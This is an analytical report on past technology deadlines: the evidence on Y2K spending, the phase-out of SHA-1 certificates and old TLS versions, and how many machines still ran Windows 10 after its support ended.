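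Small firms provide a comparison within countries. In one survey before the date change, more than 40 per cent of 14 million small American businesses planned to do nothing. Few reported trouble afterwards. Surveys abroad found more trouble. According to the Deseret News account of the committee's findings, 15 per cent of small businesses in France and 5 per cent of private firms in Britain reported computer failures. These two surveys covered different kinds of firm, so they cannot be used to judge which country did better. They suggest that faults were fairly common and that most firms survived them.

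Countries spent very different amounts on Y2K. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared 50 countries on an index of Y2K spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. The index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned countries to prepare or not, and outsiders judged readiness largely by reputation. Several countries thought to be unprepared had also done some work, but started late. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and Koskinen later said that probably half of them were not sure why they were there. By the next meeting, in June 1999, nearly all of the roughly 170 participating countries had begun a serious national effort.

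### Quiggin's case for fixing on failure

Quiggin recommended repairing most computers only when they broke, a policy called fix on failure, and vigorously repairing in advance the few systems that had to run without interruption. He had already argued for this in the Australian press before the date change.

Quiggin's argument starts from the fact that computers fail all the time. Organisations already had ways to cope with wrong bills and broken machines, and good engineers did not let safety depend on a single computer. The gates at a level crossing, for example, drop shut when the power fails. Date calculations had always been especially unreliable, and he thought that leap years must have caused many errors too minor for anyone to report. He also doubted that chips inside lifts or power stations could depend critically on the date, since a machine that did would stop as soon as a battery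 change reset its date.

Quiggin's main evidence that the danger was small was the lack of trouble during 1999. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their accounting programs met the new dates early. Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of all Y2K failures would happen in 1999, which would leave nearly twice as many (65 per cent) for later. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999. He concluded that the best estimate of such failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

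That conclusion is too confident. With three critical failures expected in 1999, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, so the quiet year was compatible with five or six in 2000. Accounting programs are also a poor guide to equipment that would not have to handle the new date until midnight on 31 December, and Gartner itself expected failures of such equipment to peak then. Even so, poorly prepared organisations had entered their new financial year without serious problems, and officials could have given that more weight. They did lower their estimates of chip failures sharply in the last quarter of 1999, but by then US federal agencies had spent about 91 per cent of their Year 2000 money.

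The case for fix on failure depends on what a failure costs. The Senate committee reported that restoring a mission-critical function would cost between $20,000 and $3.5 million and take an average of 3 to 15 days. Suppose that checking and repairing a system in advance costs $50,000. Waiting is cheaper if a failure would cost $20,000, even if the system is certain to fail, but if a failure would cost $3.5 million, early repair is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above about 1.4 per cent.

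Waiting to repair systems until they fail works less well when many fail together. If five systems break on the same morning and one team needs five days to repair each, the last will be out of service for 25 days. The risk of simultaneous failures was the main reason to treat Y2K differently from ordinary faults. Quiggin argued that the failures would be spread over many months, and Gartner's forecast supports him for business software.

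Quiggin attributes the heavy spending to lopsided incentives that encouraged managers to avoid blame. Managers who repaired everything were safe, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. The threat of lawsuits strengthened these incentives, because jurors could easily understand the problem and a company that had known about it and chosen to wait would have had a poor defence.

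He believes this is why only English-speaking countries, which rely heavily on such lawsuits, responded on a large scale. The spending figures do not fit that claim well. Sweden ranked first in the Cooperation Center's index, and some analysts told the Senate committee that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States. Fear of lawsuits may have increased American spending, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

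Quiggin also complained that nobody checked afterwards whether the money had been well spent. The Australian government accounted for its programme in a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. The final report of the American president's council ran to about 30 pages, mostly about the council's activities. Quiggin suggested appointing someone officially to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did when considering candidates for sainthood. He thought this might have reduced the overspending but doubted that it would have prevented it.

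One part of his account supports early action. By the time politicians took an interest, he wrote, the chance to fix everything cheaply had passed. A programmer who commented on Quiggin's retrospective 25 years later, *Y2K*, remembered that software developers knew about the problem in the late 1980s but did nothing about it, even when they were writing new programs or overhauling old ones. Those were good times to fix it, since they were changing and testing the software anyway.

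### Did other people's repairs protect the unprepared?

The Conversation argues that those who did nothing escaped harm because software makers sent out patches worldwide. The argument has some merit, because once a company has written a patch, another customer can use it at almost no extra cost. Knowledge can be reused in the same way. At first, engineers did not know which lifts, power stations and telephone exchanges contained faulty chips. Early starters found that the serious risks were in a small number of places, so late starters could go straight to those and use much cheaper tools.

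Quiggin objects that checks in America could not have protected Italy if, as officials had said, safety required checking vast numbers of individual devices. He also argues that if a country could safely wait and copy others, Australia should have done so.

His first objection fairly criticises what officials had said, but it does not rule out that patches helped, since many organisations used identical products. The second objection is stronger. Waiting may well have been the better choice for a small country that used mostly standard software. It could not have worked for everyone, because somebody had to write the patches and find out which chips were harmless. Waiting also did little for an organisation that had its own old programs that no outside company would repair.

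The Senate committee's list of incidents shows that a patch protected only those who installed it. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts because it had not upgraded its accounting software. Some shops charged customers' cards twice because they had not installed a free update to their payment software. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning in government buildings failed for the same reason. Repairs made by others therefore help explain why organisations that started late did well, but are a poor explanation for the success of those that installed no patches, unless the new computers and programs they bought in the late 1990s already contained the repair.

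### Exposure, hidden failures and faults found in testing

Defenders of the spending also say that America had more to lose. The Senate committee pointed out that the United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets and more closely connected systems than most countries. This is a good explanation of why countries with few computers suffered little. But Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and argues that countries with older software should have suffered more.

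The Cooperation Center's figures partly support his argument. Because its index already adjusts for the number of automated systems, a shortage of computers cannot explain why Bulgaria spent so much less than Sweden. The Center suggested that countries more dependent on computers spent proportionately more, that some countries' costs were less visible than others', and that late starters paid lower prices. The number of computers also doesn't fully measure dependence, since an office whose staff can go back to paper loses less when its computer stops. Many organisations abroad switched to manual working or kept extra staff on duty over the new year. No one seems to have measured how much this reduced the damage, so the argument about exposure is plausible but untested.

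Many failures went unreported, and Bennett told the Senate that some people abroad had later denied problems out of embarrassment. But a long power cut in Rome would have been hard to hide. The unreported failures were probably faults that somebody fixed quickly, which is how fix on failure is supposed to work.

The president's council made a similar point, though it did not intend to support its critics. In a passage that Quiggin quotes, it said that more than 70 per cent of companies in surveys had experienced Y2K faults before the new year, almost all of them unknown to the public, and concluded that most faults could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin took this to mean that most small businesses had fixed their systems when they failed. But the surveys weaken his claim about a quiet 1999, because many systems had failed that year or earlier, though apparently none of them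 critical.

The best reply to Quiggin is that tests found serious faults before they could do harm. By early 1999 engineers had found problems that needed repair in medical treatment devices, airport runway lighting, and water and electricity control systems. In a comment on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems said the team had found faults that would have affected laboratories serving millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so a laboratory that waited for its computers to fail would have faced a growing backlog while programmers looked for the cause.

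Such faults justify repairs to critical systems, which Quiggin had always supported, but they do not justify checking everything. Another commenter recalled filling in a Y2K compliance report for a calculator program that did not use the date. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports and had no systems that depended critically on dates, yet the official advice included checking its microwave ovens.

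Both sides would have repaired the systems that ran hospitals, payments and power, so they disagree only about less important ones. Evidence from small firms and from Italy suggests that much of the work on these could have waited. Nobody can say how much money waiting would have saved, because the published federal totals combine critical and less important systems. The senators were right that they could not have known in 1998 what would happen, but that is a stronger defence of the early spending than of the work that continued throughout 1999.

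### Later returns and lessons about organisation

Some of the money bought things that remained useful. Many organisations listed all their computer systems for the first time, and many found duplicates they could merge or switch off. According to a National Academies Press study of the US Air Force, Anderson and colleagues (2006) found that companies that had invested heavily in information technology before 2000 were better placed to take advantage of online business afterwards.

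That finding supports spending on new technology more than it supports date repairs. A company that replaced its old computers got a better system, while paying programmers to check old code only corrected the dates. Good management may also have led some companies both to invest more and to do better online. Some firms could not afford the expense. Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 American department stores, spent $10 million on new cash registers and other equipment, and named unexpected Y2K costs as one reason for its bankruptcy.

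The Air Force study looks at why such work is hard to organise. Researchers from the National Research Council interviewed Air Force staff soon after the date change and found that responsibility was often unclear. Almost everyone used the network and wanted control over their own part of it, but they tended to think somebody else should deal with problems that affected the whole network. The Air Force also paid for each system separately, so managers had little reason to examine how the systems worked together, even though a date fault could easily pass from one to another.

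Staff disagreed about whether computers should all be the same. Those who maintained software wanted them to be, so that they could send out a single repair. A specialist in information warfare preferred variety, because an attacker who found a hole in a standard program could use it everywhere. Both views were right for the task each side had, but a central Y2K office could not satisfy both.

Managers often could not say where a system began and ended, what it did or who relied on it. Before it began its Y2K work, the Defense Department as a whole did not know how many mission-critical systems it had. An organisation without this information cannot estimate how long its repairs will take, so it cannot work out how long it can safely wait to start them. It is therefore worth making an inventory of systems early, even when the repairs can wait.

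## SHA-1 and old TLS versions: scans of websites before and after the deadlines

Outsiders could not see unrepaired Y2K programs, so most of the figures on them come from the organisations that ran them. Websites are easier to study, because anyone can connect to one and read its certificate. Researchers and companies did so repeatedly while the industry phased out SHA-1 and the old versions of TLS. In November 2016 the security company Venafi estimated that 35 per cent of websites still used SHA-1, as Dark Reading (2016) reported. A month earlier, Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) gave a figure of 0.8 per cent, based on data from the Firefox browser. The two figures differ mainly because Venafi and Mozilla counted different things.

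### How a collision becomes a forged certificate

A certificate authority signs a certificate's hash, not the certificate itself. When a browser receives the certificate, it recalculates the hash and checks that the signature matches. The signature is therefore also valid for any other file with the same hash.

An attacker who can produce collisions starts by making two certificates with the same hash. One is an ordinary certificate for a website the attacker owns. The other names somebody else's website or lets its holder issue further certificates. The attacker asks an authority to sign the ordinary one and copies the signature onto the other, which browsers then accept as genuine.

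Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, describe an attack that produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash that display different images. The attack requires both files to begin with the same content. Someone forging a certificate usually wants two files that differ from the start, which requires a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks both openings and then calculates endings that make the hashes match. The forger must also predict every character that the certificate authority will sign, so authorities can make the attack harder by putting random digits in each certificate's serial number.

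A forged certificate can name any website, including one whose owner gave up SHA-1 years ago, so replacing a site's own certificate did little to protect it. Sites were protected when certificate authorities stopped signing with SHA-1 and browsers stopped accepting it. Website owners had even less reason to act alone than the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's example, which could at least remove part of their risk by screening their own bags.

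### MD5 and the Flame forgery

The industry had already had to retire another hash function, MD5, which dates from 1992. A team led by Xiaoyun Wang demonstrated MD5 collisions in 2004. In 2008, other researchers used a chosen-prefix collision to create a rogue certificate authority that could have impersonated any website. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many other businesses, writes in *SHA-1 Deprecation* that browser makers took until 2013 to drop MD5 completely.

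In May 2012 investigators found Flame, advanced spying software aimed at the Middle East, which researchers have linked to governments. Its makers had forged a signature that Windows accepted, so if they could intercept a computer's connection to Windows Update, they could send it Flame in place of a genuine update. Stevens and colleagues report that analysis of the signature proved its makers had used a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 that was secret at the time. Hidden attacks of this kind may have shortened the margins for SHA-1.

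Technical difficulty does not explain the delay. Prince points out that even the first versions of Internet Explorer supported SHA-1 as well as MD5, so almost nobody lost access. According to Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014), some companies and schools had problems when Google's Chrome browser disabled MD5, because the proxy software that handled their web traffic, supplied by leading vendors, still relied on it.

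### From advice to a timetable

NIST's 2006 notice on SHA-1 applied to federal agencies, and for years nobody set a deadline for the rest of the web. In 2011 the CA/Browser Forum recommended that certificate authorities move away from SHA-1 as soon as possible, but its rules let them keep using it until most people's browsers supported SHA-256, one of the SHA-2 hash functions that replaced SHA-1. Attacks were becoming cheaper. In 2012 Schneier estimated that a collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018, a price he thought criminals could afford.

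Microsoft's November 2013 policy gave three years' notice, according to Entrust's *Google Is Sun Setting SHA-1 in Upcoming Chrome Releases* (2014). Google penalized delay sooner. In September 2014, it announced that Chrome would downgrade the security status it showed for sites with SHA-1 certificates in stages, starting with those whose certificates expired latest.

| Chrome version | Expires January–May 2016 | Expires June–December 2016 | Expires 2017 or later |
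|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (November 2014) | No mark | No mark | Lock with yellow triangle |
| 40 (after the holidays) | No mark | Lock with yellow triangle | Blank page, as for a site without encryption |
| 41 (2015) | Lock with yellow triangle | Lock with yellow triangle | Lock with red cross |

An owner who had bought a three-year SHA-1 certificate in early 2014 would see a mark against the site by the end of the year, although no browser planned to block it before 2017. Like the small early fine in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, the mark gave owners a reason to act at once. In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum voted 27 to 1 that certificate authorities should stop issuing new SHA-1 certificates in January 2016. Members also agreed that, from January 2015, authorities should not issue any that expired after 1 January 2017.

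### Requests for more time

On 2 October 2015 Symantec, a large certificate authority, proposed letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates for another year. Andrews (2015), in *Ballot 152*, explained that a few very large customers had thousands of certificates to replace and made no system changes at the end of the year. Microsoft's representative endorsed the proposal, even though the company had chosen the original date. Andrews accepted that a longer period would give attackers more time, but thought random serial numbers already guarded against an attack.

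Symantec withdrew the proposal ten days later. Stevens and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to new research that had lowered the estimated cost of a collision to between $75,000 and $120,000. Some of them had produced that estimate, so they were judging the influence of their own work, but the timing supports their account.

The customers' difficulties were real. Coclin (2015) wrote a week later in *Ballot 152* that several large networks used public certificates outside browsers and needed time to replace hardware. In February 2016 Mozilla allowed Symantec to issue nine new SHA-1 certificates to the payment processor Worldpay, according to SecurityWeek. Mozilla also recorded that Symantec issued five certificates in 2016 that customers had requested in 2015. Some authorities avoided the rule by withdrawing older authority certificates from the public system and continuing to use them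 to issue SHA-1 certificates for old devices.

Browser makers then blocked SHA-1 at slightly different times. Whalley (2016), in *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, scheduled the change for the end of January 2017, but let companies with their own internal certificate authorities keep SHA-1 until 2019. Mozilla extended its block to all Firefox users on 24 February 2017, the day after Google and CWI announced their collision. Microsoft planned its block for February but introduced it in May. According to DigiCert (2017), Apple planned for Safari to show a warning from the spring, but users could click past it.

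Mozilla was careful about blocking SHA-1 because an earlier restriction, in January 2016, had caused trouble for users whose office equipment intercepted encrypted traffic and replaced websites' certificates with its own. If such equipment used SHA-1 on connections to Mozilla's update servers, a block could stop Firefox from downloading a fix. Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* describes a December 2016 test in which its engineers sent some users an add-on that connected to a Mozilla website and reported which certificate it received. All of the roughly 2.8 million successful connections used the genuine certificate chain. Mozilla then blocked SHA-1 for a growing share of users and watched for failures.

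### Why the counts differ

The available counts cover about two years and use several samples. The PKI Consortium's *What Will Happen With SHA-1 and Browser Users on January 1st, 2016?* (2015) gives a figure for leading sites, and AffirmTrust's *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017* gives one for certificates. Venafi later published a second estimate of its own.

| Date | What was in the sample | Result | Source |
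|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | HTTPS sites among the million most popular | 19.5% had SHA-1 certificates expiring in 2016 or later | Researchers' scan |
| December 2015 | Top 200,000 sites | 84.1% supported SHA-2 | PKI Consortium |
| May 2016 | Web use in Firefox | 3.5% SHA-1 | Mozilla |
| October 2016 | Web use in Firefox | 0.8% SHA-1 | Mozilla |
| November 2016 | 11 million public websites | 35% SHA-1 | Dark Reading |
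| November 2016 | Certificates found online | 2.5% SHA-1 | AffirmTrust |
| Winter 2016–17 | Connections in Firefox 50 | 0.09% SHA-1 | Mozilla |
| After February 2017 | 33 million public websites | 21% SHA-1 | Venafi |

The 19.5 per cent figure understates the share of sites using SHA-1 certificates at the time, because the researchers counted only the sites that Chrome would mark as less secure. This left out SHA-1 certificates due to expire during 2015. The omission could be large, since 41.6 per cent of sites had certificates with less than a year to run.

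Mozilla's figures are low because busy websites count for more in them. Suppose ten of 1,000 websites receive 95 per cent of all visits and the other 990 share the rest equally. If those ten stop using SHA-1 and half of the others do not, 49.5 per cent of websites still use it, but they receive only 2.5 per cent of visits. Venafi itself found that most popular sites had stopped using SHA-1.

Popularity can't explain the whole gap. SecurityWeek's *1/3 of Websites Use SHA-1 Certificates Despite Looming Deadline* describes Venafi's sample as IPv4 websites, which are sites reached through the internet's older system of numerical addresses. Thirty-five per cent of those 11 million sites is about 3.9 million. Around the same time, Mozilla found only about 300,000 machines with SHA-1 certificates from authorities that browsers trusted in a scan of all IPv4 addresses. Many belonged to payment processors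 and were not part of the web. Another 11 per cent had revoked certificates for the login page of one make of network equipment.

The most likely explanation is that Venafi also counted certificates that owners had signed themselves, such as those on office routers. Browsers had never trusted these, so the 2017 cut-off would have had little effect on them. Venafi then applied its 35 per cent figure to the world's 173 million active websites and estimated that 61 million were at risk. That estimate is unreliable because one address can serve thousands of websites and another may belong to a device such as a printer. Venafi also sold tools for finding and replacing old certificates, so it had an interest in reporting a large number.

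Venafi's later sample of 33 million websites was three times as large as its first. Venafi found SHA-1 on 21 per cent of them, or 6.9 million sites, which is more SHA-1 sites than the first sample contained. The lower percentage therefore does not show that two-fifths of the problem had disappeared.

Mozilla's figures are the best guide to how many people would notice the cut-off, and the count of 300,000 machines is more useful for finding systems that nobody had dealt with. Neither measures the risk of forgery, because one forged certificate would have been enough to deceive visitors even to a site that had stopped using SHA-1 long before.

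### What the warnings and cut-offs achieved

In 2015, ten years after the first warning, SHA-1 still accounted for more than half of encrypted traffic in Firefox, according to Softpedia's *Firefox 51 to show "Untrusted Connection" error for sites using digital certificates* (2016). Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017) reports that the share was well under 0.1 per cent by the time Firefox blocked it for everyone. Most of the web therefore waited about nine years to start replacing SHA-1, and the work took a little over two years from Chrome's announcement.

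Nearly all the traffic moved before any major browser blocked SHA-1. Owners were responding to the announced date and the early marks, or receiving SHA-2 certificates when they renewed, and these causes are hard to separate. Certificates expire, so once authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates, the old ones would eventually have disappeared even without warnings. But the early-2015 scan included about 15,000 certificates issued that January, and two-thirds of them already used SHA-256. The ban on new SHA-1 certificates had not yet forced this change, because authorities could still issue them for another year.

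All ordinary websites were subject to the warnings, so there is no unwarned group to compare them with. The closest available comparison is with card payment systems, which do not use a browser and so were outside the control of Chrome and Firefox. Stevens and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 10 per cent of these systems still used SHA-1 in 2017, more than a hundred times its share of Firefox connections. But card terminals are also harder to update than websites, so the browser makers achieved less than this gap implies.

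### Users whose devices could not follow

The long wait did give people time to replace devices that could not read SHA-2 certificates. In late 2015 Prince tested connections to Cloudflare's network, which had more than 2.2 billion visitors a month, and found that at least 98.31 per cent of browsers supported SHA-2. He estimated that the remaining 1.69 per cent represented more than 37 million people. They included users of early versions of Windows XP and of some Android phones less than five years old.

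These users were concentrated in poorer countries. The share of browsers without SHA-2 support was 6.08 per cent in China, 5.39 per cent in Cameroon and 5.25 per cent in Yemen, compared with 0.74 per cent in the United States. Prince argued that the cut-off would take encryption away from people living under repression or in war zones, who needed it most.

He proposed that websites send SHA-2 certificates to modern browsers and SHA-1 certificates to old ones. Cloudflare offered this to its paying customers, and Facebook and Alibaba were already doing it. Cloudflare and Facebook also proposed a new "Legacy Verified" certificate, which certificate authorities would issue only to organisations that kept SHA-1 away from modern browsers.

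The PKI Consortium, which represents the certificate industry, replied that most leading websites had already changed, so owners of old devices must have found a way to cope. Someone with an old copy of Windows XP, for example, could install Firefox, which supported SHA-2. But Prince had already pointed out that when Mozilla moved its own website to SHA-2, Firefox downloads fell because people with old browsers could not open the download page.

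A better objection to Prince's proposal was that every new SHA-1 certificate gave attackers another chance to obtain a signature they could copy. Modern browsers would accept SHA-1 until 2017, so a forgery made in 2016 could have deceived their users as well as people on old devices. Limiting the certificates to approved companies would have reduced that risk but not removed it. Once modern browsers refused SHA-1, the risk would have fallen mainly on users of old devices, whose alternative was often no encryption at all. Prince's case was therefore weak for 2016 but stronger for later years. The proposal had no apparent support from browser makers, but Stevens and colleagues noted that Cloudflare was still selling SHA-1 certificates in 2017.

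### SHA-1 after the cut-off

The certificate industry took nine more years to deal with the last uses of SHA-1. In 2022 the CA/Browser Forum banned it from some of the messages that tell browsers whether a certificate is still valid. Its 2026 ballot on the surviving certificates of subordinate authorities also stopped authorities from using SHA-1 to sign their lists of revoked certificates. Issuers approved the ballot by 26 votes to none and browser makers by four to none. In March, Zacharopoulos (2026) pointed out in *Revocation of SHA-1 subCAs* that the summary of the new rule did not make clear that authorities had to revoke their old certificates.

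After NIST's 2030 deadline, the US government will not buy encryption products that still contain SHA-1. These products need government validation, and in 2022 NIST advised makers to apply well in advance because a backlog often builds up before a deadline. An organisation that doesn't allow for this backlog when calculating its last safe starting date will start too late.

### Old versions of TLS

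Each time a browser connects to a website, the browser and server negotiate which version of TLS to use. A server can therefore support an old version for years after people have stopped using it. This can put users at risk. The POODLE attack of 2014, for example, exploited browsers' ability to fall back to SSL 3, the predecessor of TLS.

*Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) measured the use of protocol versions in 319 billion connections from universities and research networks, mostly in North America, between February 2012 and March 2018. It measured server support through scans of the whole IPv4 address space from August 2015 onward. TLS 1.0 fell from nearly all connections in early 2012 to 2.8 per cent in February 2018. SSL 3 accounted for less than 0.01 per cent of connections by then, but almost a quarter of servers still supported it in May 2018, down from more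 than 45 per cent in September 2015.

Websites and browsers kept using TLS 1.0 after a weakness in it became known. In September 2011 researchers published BEAST, an attack that could decrypt some traffic under that version, but few servers or browsers then supported a safer version. Browser makers found a way to block the attack without changing version, and use of TLS 1.2 did not start growing quickly until late 2013. Some experts also advised websites to switch to RC4, an encryption method that BEAST did not affect. From 2013 researchers published increasingly serious attacks on RC4, so website owners who had followed the advice had to change again. Their experience supports the argument for waiting when a replacement may also prove unsafe.

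The decline of RC4 also shows that browser makers do not always have to force a change. Its share of connections fell from 60 per cent in August 2013 to almost none in March 2018. The fall began about 18 months before most browsers stopped offering RC4, as website owners moved away from it. By 2018, 19.1 per cent of about 150,000 popular sites still supported RC4, but only one depended on it, down from 4,248 in 2013.

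Website owners moved fastest in an emergency. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, became public in April 2014, when at least 23.7 per cent of servers were vulnerable by one estimate. News coverage was heavy, and the share fell below 2 per cent within a month. But 0.32 per cent were still vulnerable four years later, although a patch had been available throughout.

Large organisations won more time for old TLS than they had for SHA-1. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which sets rules for businesses that handle card payments, first told businesses to stop relying on SSL and early TLS by June 2016. In December 2015, two months after Symantec withdrew its request for more time on SHA-1, the council extended the deadline to June 2018. There was no new estimate of a cheap attack on TLS 1.0 like the one on SHA-1 that had undermined Symantec's case.

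In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in the first half of 2020. Mozilla did so in March 2020 but soon reversed the change, because some government websites with information about Covid-19 still needed the old versions. It removed them again that summer. The IETF formally retired both versions in March 2021 with RFC 8996.

In the newest measurement, *A Client-Side Seat to TLS Deployment* (Birghan and van der Merwe) found that TLS 1.0 and 1.1 together made up less than 0.1 per cent of use in Firefox. As with SSL 3, the share of servers that still support them may be much larger than their share of use.

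Hosting companies can speed up a change without threatening anyone. Holz, Amann and colleagues (2019), in *The Era of TLS 1.3*, scanned more than 275 million domains and found that early adoption of TLS 1.3 was faster than that of any previous version. They attributed much of this to hosting services and content delivery networks such as Cloudflare, which can switch on a new version for all their customers at once. The owners of those websites did not have to do anything, which also matters for post-quantum encryption. An organisation that runs its own servers still has to make the change itself.

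## Unsupported software: counts of machines still running it

A computer keeps working after support for its operating system ends, so its owner may notice no difference, whereas a website that kept its SHA-1 certificate lost visitors once browsers rejected the certificate. Microsoft stopped free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. By the best-known count, which measures visits to websites, about two in five Windows computers still ran it that month, and a quarter did a year later. Other counts from around the deadline range from 26 per cent to nearly 60 per cent.

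### How risk grows after support ends

Many of the flaws discovered after a version of Windows loses support are found in newer versions, which share much of its code. When Microsoft releases a patch for Windows 11, attackers can compare the software before and after the change to work out what the flaw was, a technique called patch diffing, and then check whether they can use the same flaw against Windows 10.

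Libeer (2026), in *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11*, compared the two systems nine months after the deadline, using data from Lansweeper, a company whose software lists the computers on an organisation's network. The average Windows 10 machine had 1,903 known vulnerabilities and the average Windows 11 machine had 652. Attackers had already exploited 2.4 per cent of the Windows 10 flaws, or about 46 per machine. Libeer reports that this rate is roughly 1.7 times the Windows 11 rate, which implies about nine exploited flaws per Windows 11 machine. The gap is therefore about five to one for exploited flaws, compared with three to one for all known flaws. Lansweeper sells tools for finding old machines, so it benefits from alarming figures, but machines that no longer receive security updates do accumulate unpatched flaws.

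### Three Windows deadlines

Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014 and for Windows 7 in January 2020. Owners had plenty of time to prepare, since the version most of them moved to had been on sale for about four and a half years before each deadline. For Windows 10, the equivalent period was four years.

StatCounter, a web analytics company, counted Windows 7 and Windows 10 in the same way, so its figures allow the closest comparison. Windows 7 had a share of 41.9 per cent in January 2018, two years before its support deadline, according to TechPowerUp, and 24.9 per cent in its last supported month, according to TechRadar's *Windows 10 end of life has been and gone* (2025). AleksandarK's *Windows 11 Gains 3% in OS Market Share* gives Windows 10 a share of 61 per cent a year before its October 2025 deadline. That share was 41.7 per cent in the month of the deadline. By October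 2026 it had fallen to 25.2 per cent, according to WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026).

Windows 10 seems to have kept a larger share of users at its deadline because they started moving later. Windows 11 overtook it only in July 2025, three months before support ended, whereas Windows 10 had overtaken Windows 7 two years before the older system's deadline. TechRadar took the larger share to mean that people had been far happier to leave Windows 7, but Windows 10 lost 19 percentage points in its last supported year alone, more than twice the yearly rate of Windows 7, which lost 17 over its last two.

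Windows 7 took about three years after its deadline to level off at a very small share. Windows 10 lost 40 per cent of its share in the first year. If it keeps losing share at that rate, about 9 per cent of Windows computers will still run it in October 2028.

A few machines keep running unsupported software for much longer than that. Windows 11 came out in October 2021, more than seven years after support for XP ended. Hellard's *Windows 11 has fewer users than both Windows 7 and Windows XP* reports that an early Lansweeper scan still found more XP users than Windows 11 users. In October 2026 XP still had 0.04 per cent of StatCounter's total.

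### What the Windows 10 counts include

StatCounter counts visits to websites, so a computer that someone uses all day counts for more than one that goes online once a week, and a machine that never opens a web page does not count at all. The company does not separate home computers from business ones.

Moody's *Windows 10 End of Life* (2025) reports that 26 per cent of the machines organisations managed with Action1's patching software still ran Windows 10 at the deadline. Action1's customers had already chosen a tool for keeping computers up to date, so they were probably ahead of most. SecurityWeek's *Windows 10 Still on Over 40% of Devices* (2025) gives two further counts. TeamViewer, which makes remote-support software, found Windows 10 on more than 40 per cent of the machines that had recently received such support. The security company Kaspersky found it on 53 per cent of its customers'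 devices and nearly 60 per cent of those belonging to companies. Kaspersky's figure for companies is more than twice Action1's, so neither can be assumed to represent businesses in general.

Lansweeper has published figures for several dates, and *Are You Prepared for Windows 10 End of Life?* (Dochy, 2025) gives its count for the month before the deadline. HP told investors in May 2026 that about 30 per cent of its installed base still ran Windows 10 (Windows Latest, 2026).

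| Date | What was in the sample | Windows 10 share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Organisations' computers listed by Lansweeper | 39.9% | Dochy |
| October 2025 | Visits to websites | 41.7% | TechRadar |
| October 2025 | Computers receiving help through TeamViewer | Over 40% | SecurityWeek |
| October 2025 | Kaspersky customers | 53% | SecurityWeek |
| October 2025 | Computers managed with Action1 | 26% | Moody |
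| May 2026 | HP's installed base | About 30% | Windows Latest |
| June 2026 | Organisations' computers listed by Lansweeper | 18.6% | Libeer |
| July 2026 | Organisations' computers listed by Lansweeper | 16.9% | Libeer |
| October 2026 | Visits to websites | 25.2% | WinFuture |

Computer Weekly's *A fifth of PC devices still on Windows 10* gives a Lansweeper figure of almost 22 per cent. This appears to come from the same data as the 16.9 per cent figure, because both articles report Windows 11 at 78.8 per cent. Some of the machines not on Windows 11 ran versions older than Windows 10. The five-point difference between the two figures is not a decline over time.

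Lansweeper's own figures also differ slightly from each other. Dochy put Windows 10's share at 39.9 per cent in September 2025, but Libeer later wrote that it was in the low to middle 40s when support ended the next month. The company's customers were certainly leaving Windows 10, but its figures for the deadline could be off by a few percentage points.

Between the deadline and June 2026, about a tenth of the remaining Windows 10 machines disappeared from the data each month. Windows 10's share fell by about a tenth again from June to July, from 18.6 to 16.9 per cent, so the data barely support Libeer's further claim that migration had "slowed to a crawl" by July. Fewer machines moved each month mainly because fewer were left. One month is limited evidence, but there was no sign yet of a group of machines that would never move.

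Web counts fluctuate more. 3DTested's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction, nears 75% market share* reported that StatCounter's figure for Windows 10 fell from around 45 per cent in late 2025 to 26.3 per cent by early 2026. By August it was back at about 30 per cent, though it is unlikely that so many people had reinstalled an unsupported system. WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) notes that sudden jumps on single continents had distorted some earlier months, whereas September's fall appeared everywhere. October's fall did too, so the latest figure is more credible than those from the spring and summer.

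### Why owners stay

Hardware was at first a serious obstacle to upgrading to Windows 11, which requires a particular kind of security chip. Lansweeper's early estimate, based on 30 million computers in 60,000 organisations, was that only 44.5 per cent could take the automatic upgrade. By July 2026, only 2.8 per cent of the Windows 10 machines in its data had unsuitable hardware. Organisations had presumably replaced many of the old computers, and some owners only needed to switch on a chip they already had. Hardware could still hold back a larger share of home users, who may keep old computers for longer.

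Specialised equipment now better explains the delay at many organisations. In Libeer's data, Windows 10 ran on 23 per cent of Windows machines in healthcare and pharmaceuticals, 22.7 per cent in consumer businesses and retail, and 18 per cent in manufacturing, compared with 11 to 12 per cent in technology, telecoms and logistics. Dochy told Computer Weekly that changing a medical device's operating system can mean recertifying the device. Only 1.1 per cent of healthcare's Windows 10 machines had unsuitable hardware, so most of the sector's delay comes from approval, testing and planning. Even if a hospital starts early, it cannot finish upgrading equipment that needs the maker's approval until the maker gives it.

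Windows 10 ran on 21.4 per cent of machines at small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 16.6 per cent at large companies. Dochy says smaller firms lag because they cannot buy in bulk and often have no computer staff. This is plausible, but the gap is less than half the one between healthcare and technology.

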